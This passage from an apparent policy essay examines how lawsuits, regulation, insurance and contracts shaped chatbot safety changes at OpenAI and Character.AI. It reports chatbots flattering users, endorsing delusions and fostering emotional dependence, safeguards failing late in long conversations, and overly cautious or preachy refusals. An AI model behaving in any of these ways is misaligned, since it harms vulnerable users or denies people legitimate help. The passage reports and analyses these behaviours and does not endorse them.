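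Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represents other plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step. But Jain told Nolan that the company had not changed the features that make people, including adults, dependent, and had not dealt with the effects of suddenly cutting off teenagers who were already attached to a character. The ban is an example of both the protection and the withdrawal of service that liability might encourage.

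OpenAI has made more changes, including some to how it trains its models. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most*. The company said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak earlier than planned, and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A chatbot might correctly suggest a helpline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later.

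A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, turn off memory and get an alert if the system detected acute distress. The company also planned to send some sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning before they reply. It said this work was already under way.

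OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages on 16 September 2025. In *Building towards age prediction*, the company said it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. It began a wide rollout in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the software uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is usually active. When the user's age is uncertain, OpenAI applies the restrictions for minors, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. The restrictions cover material such as romantic role play and depictions of self-harm, so they would do little for a 16-year-old whose chatbot agreed with a delusion.

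On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them began building their own versions. These may lack ChatGPT's crisis alerts and break reminders, so withdrawing a risky model can move some of its most attached users to less safe chatbots.

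### Measured effects

The best evidence of a change in training comes from the October 2025 update to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company trained the model to avoid endorsing delusions and to encourage relationships with other people. In the table of OpenAI's results, the first and last columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5.

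| Subject of conversation | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in actual use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Satisfactory replies in difficult automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI decided which replies counted as satisfactory, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures on satisfactory replies also do not measure whether fewer users became psychotic or attempted suicide.

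Even so, the update is evidence against the view that lawsuits lead only to filters and disclaimers. It addressed delusions and emotional reliance, the second being a harm for which English negligence law usually gives no damages. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard release tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's next major update focused on harm that is easier to sue over. In May 2026, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described temporary notes that carry warning signs of suicide, self-harm and violence towards others from one conversation to the next. In long test conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still failed. In ordinary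 conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that a precaution can be narrow enough not to bother users who aren't at risk.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". This shows that customers push back against too much caution, but not that lawsuits caused the excessive caution.

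None of these announcements includes a budget. OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians contributed to the October update, but not what it paid them or how much computing power it used. Outsiders cannot tell whether total alignment spending rose or whether the company moved staff from other safety work. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very advanced AI, but the eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that it never delivered.

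### How much the lawsuits contributed

OpenAI made some of the changes before the Raines sued in late August 2025. It withdrew its flattering update in April. In early August, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependence, and it introduced reminders to take breaks. Public complaints and the company's own testing better explain these steps, although its lawyers could already see the lawsuits against Character.AI.

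The argument that legal pressure influenced OpenAI is stronger for its announcements in late August and September. Their timing is hard to dismiss as coincidence, and OpenAI mentioned the recent cases. But the lawsuit may have affected when the company announced parental controls more than whether it built them, since it said it was already working on ways for families to use ChatGPT together.

Regulators and politicians were also active. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025, five days before OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction. Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors came about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243, and a day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

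Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. Reuters reported in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content, which it could not easily do without separating adults from children.

GPT-4o's retirement is the hardest change to interpret. Futurism points out that the model was at the centre of nearly a dozen lawsuits, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. But companies also retire old models to save money, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could still use the retired models in their own products. A company worried mainly about the model's safety would have had reason to withdraw it from them too.

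OpenAI denies that lawsuits drive its safety work. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". The company has an interest in saying so, because admitting that lawsuits drive this work would suggest that it had neglected the problem until families sued.

Comparing companies gives limited evidence of whether lawsuits cause these changes. Anthropic was not a defendant in any of the 13 suits that ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted in November 2025, but by then it was also measuring and reducing sycophancy. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters after Reuters exposed internal guidelines that allowed romantic conversations with children. Both examples suggest that developers make some of these changes without being sued, but legal pressure may still have contributed, because a company can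 respond to lawsuits against its competitors. As Weil says, companies respond to the expectation of liability, which they can have before any court awards damages.

The lawsuits probably sped up some protections for teenagers and people in crisis. It is much less certain that they caused the improvements in training.

### Insurance

Insurance can preserve or weaken a developer's incentive to spend on alignment. If the premium always equals the expected harm, the developer in the example faces the same trade-off as before and still spends £9 million. If the insurer instead charges a flat £10 million and pays all the claims, the developer saves nothing by spending more on alignment, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests reducing moral hazard by tying liability to specific checks on how an AI system behaves.

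Insurers need to know how risky a chatbot is. They can easily check for parental controls, but assessing a model's training requires expertise and access that few insurers have. *Operational Agency* argues that documented safety practices would give insurers the information they need, and that AI insurance could develop as cyber insurance did, with lower premiums for companies that use particular security measures. Such discounts might still favour filters over training unless insurers also test the model's replies.

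Some insurers are selling cover for AI while others are avoiding it. *Acting with AI* reports that Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB have introduced AI liability policies, and cites lawyers who think ordinary business insurance may cover some of the claims in the Texas families' suit against Character.AI. But in January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to use their own exclusions.

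When insurers exclude these claims, a wealthy developer has more reason to be careful because it will pay them itself. If a company has few assets, the exclusion mostly means that injured users go unpaid. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance addresses this by allowing a company to release a chatbot only if it has insurance or enough capital to cover the risk itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise treats companies' inability to pay as a problem that insurers could help to correct. Under compulsory insurance, however, cautious insurers could decide which chatbots people may use, and small developers would find cover hardest to obtain.

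### Passing liability to deployers

A developer can also reduce its share of the cost of harm by contract. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on the developer's model, under a licence that requires it to reimburse the developer for any claims. An injured user can still sue the developer, because two businesses cannot sign away a third person's rights, but the small company ultimately pays if it has the money.

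Passing liability down the supply chain, from a model's developer to a small company that builds a chatbot on it, favours filters over changes to training, even under strict liability. The small company can add an age check, a filter and better standing instructions, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain it, but has little financial reason to do so if someone else pays for the harm.

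The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised such arrangements in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, the organisations that put AI systems into use. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources than developers, and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

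A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI under English law, with negligence applying where there is no contract. The UKJT also thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, which gives them another reason to sell their models to other businesses rather than run chatbots themselves.

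In theory, contracts could give developers a reason to make their models less sycophantic, because a deployer that expects to pay for harm should offer less for a sycophantic model. But this works only if deployers can measure sycophancy and have other models to choose from. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to study a market in which competing businesses use the same provider's model. It finds that competition generally makes those businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of the safety it creates.

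If the original supplier is liable, a model developer might stop selling to mental health apps, including careful ones. Something similar happened with medical implants. In the 1980s DuPont sold a material that another company used in jaw implants. The implants failed, their maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which later stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Downstream Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for implants then fell compared with those for other medical devices. The comparison is limited because DuPont did not design its material for implants, whereas a chatbot developer trains its model to talk to people.

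The Joint Committee proposes regulation that would require everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system to take steps to prevent harm, depending on their role (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A model developer could not transfer that duty by contract. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* also listed inadequate liability and redress among the gaps in British law, and suggested that a statutory duty to prevent harm may be necessary.

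Another of the Joint Committee's proposals could conflict with these aims. Rijo reports that the committee wants to ban the use of AI for "emotional inference", leaving the exact list of prohibited practices to a public consultation. A broadly worded ban could cover software that detects when a user is in distress, which is one of the main precautions that courts may expect chatbot developers to take.
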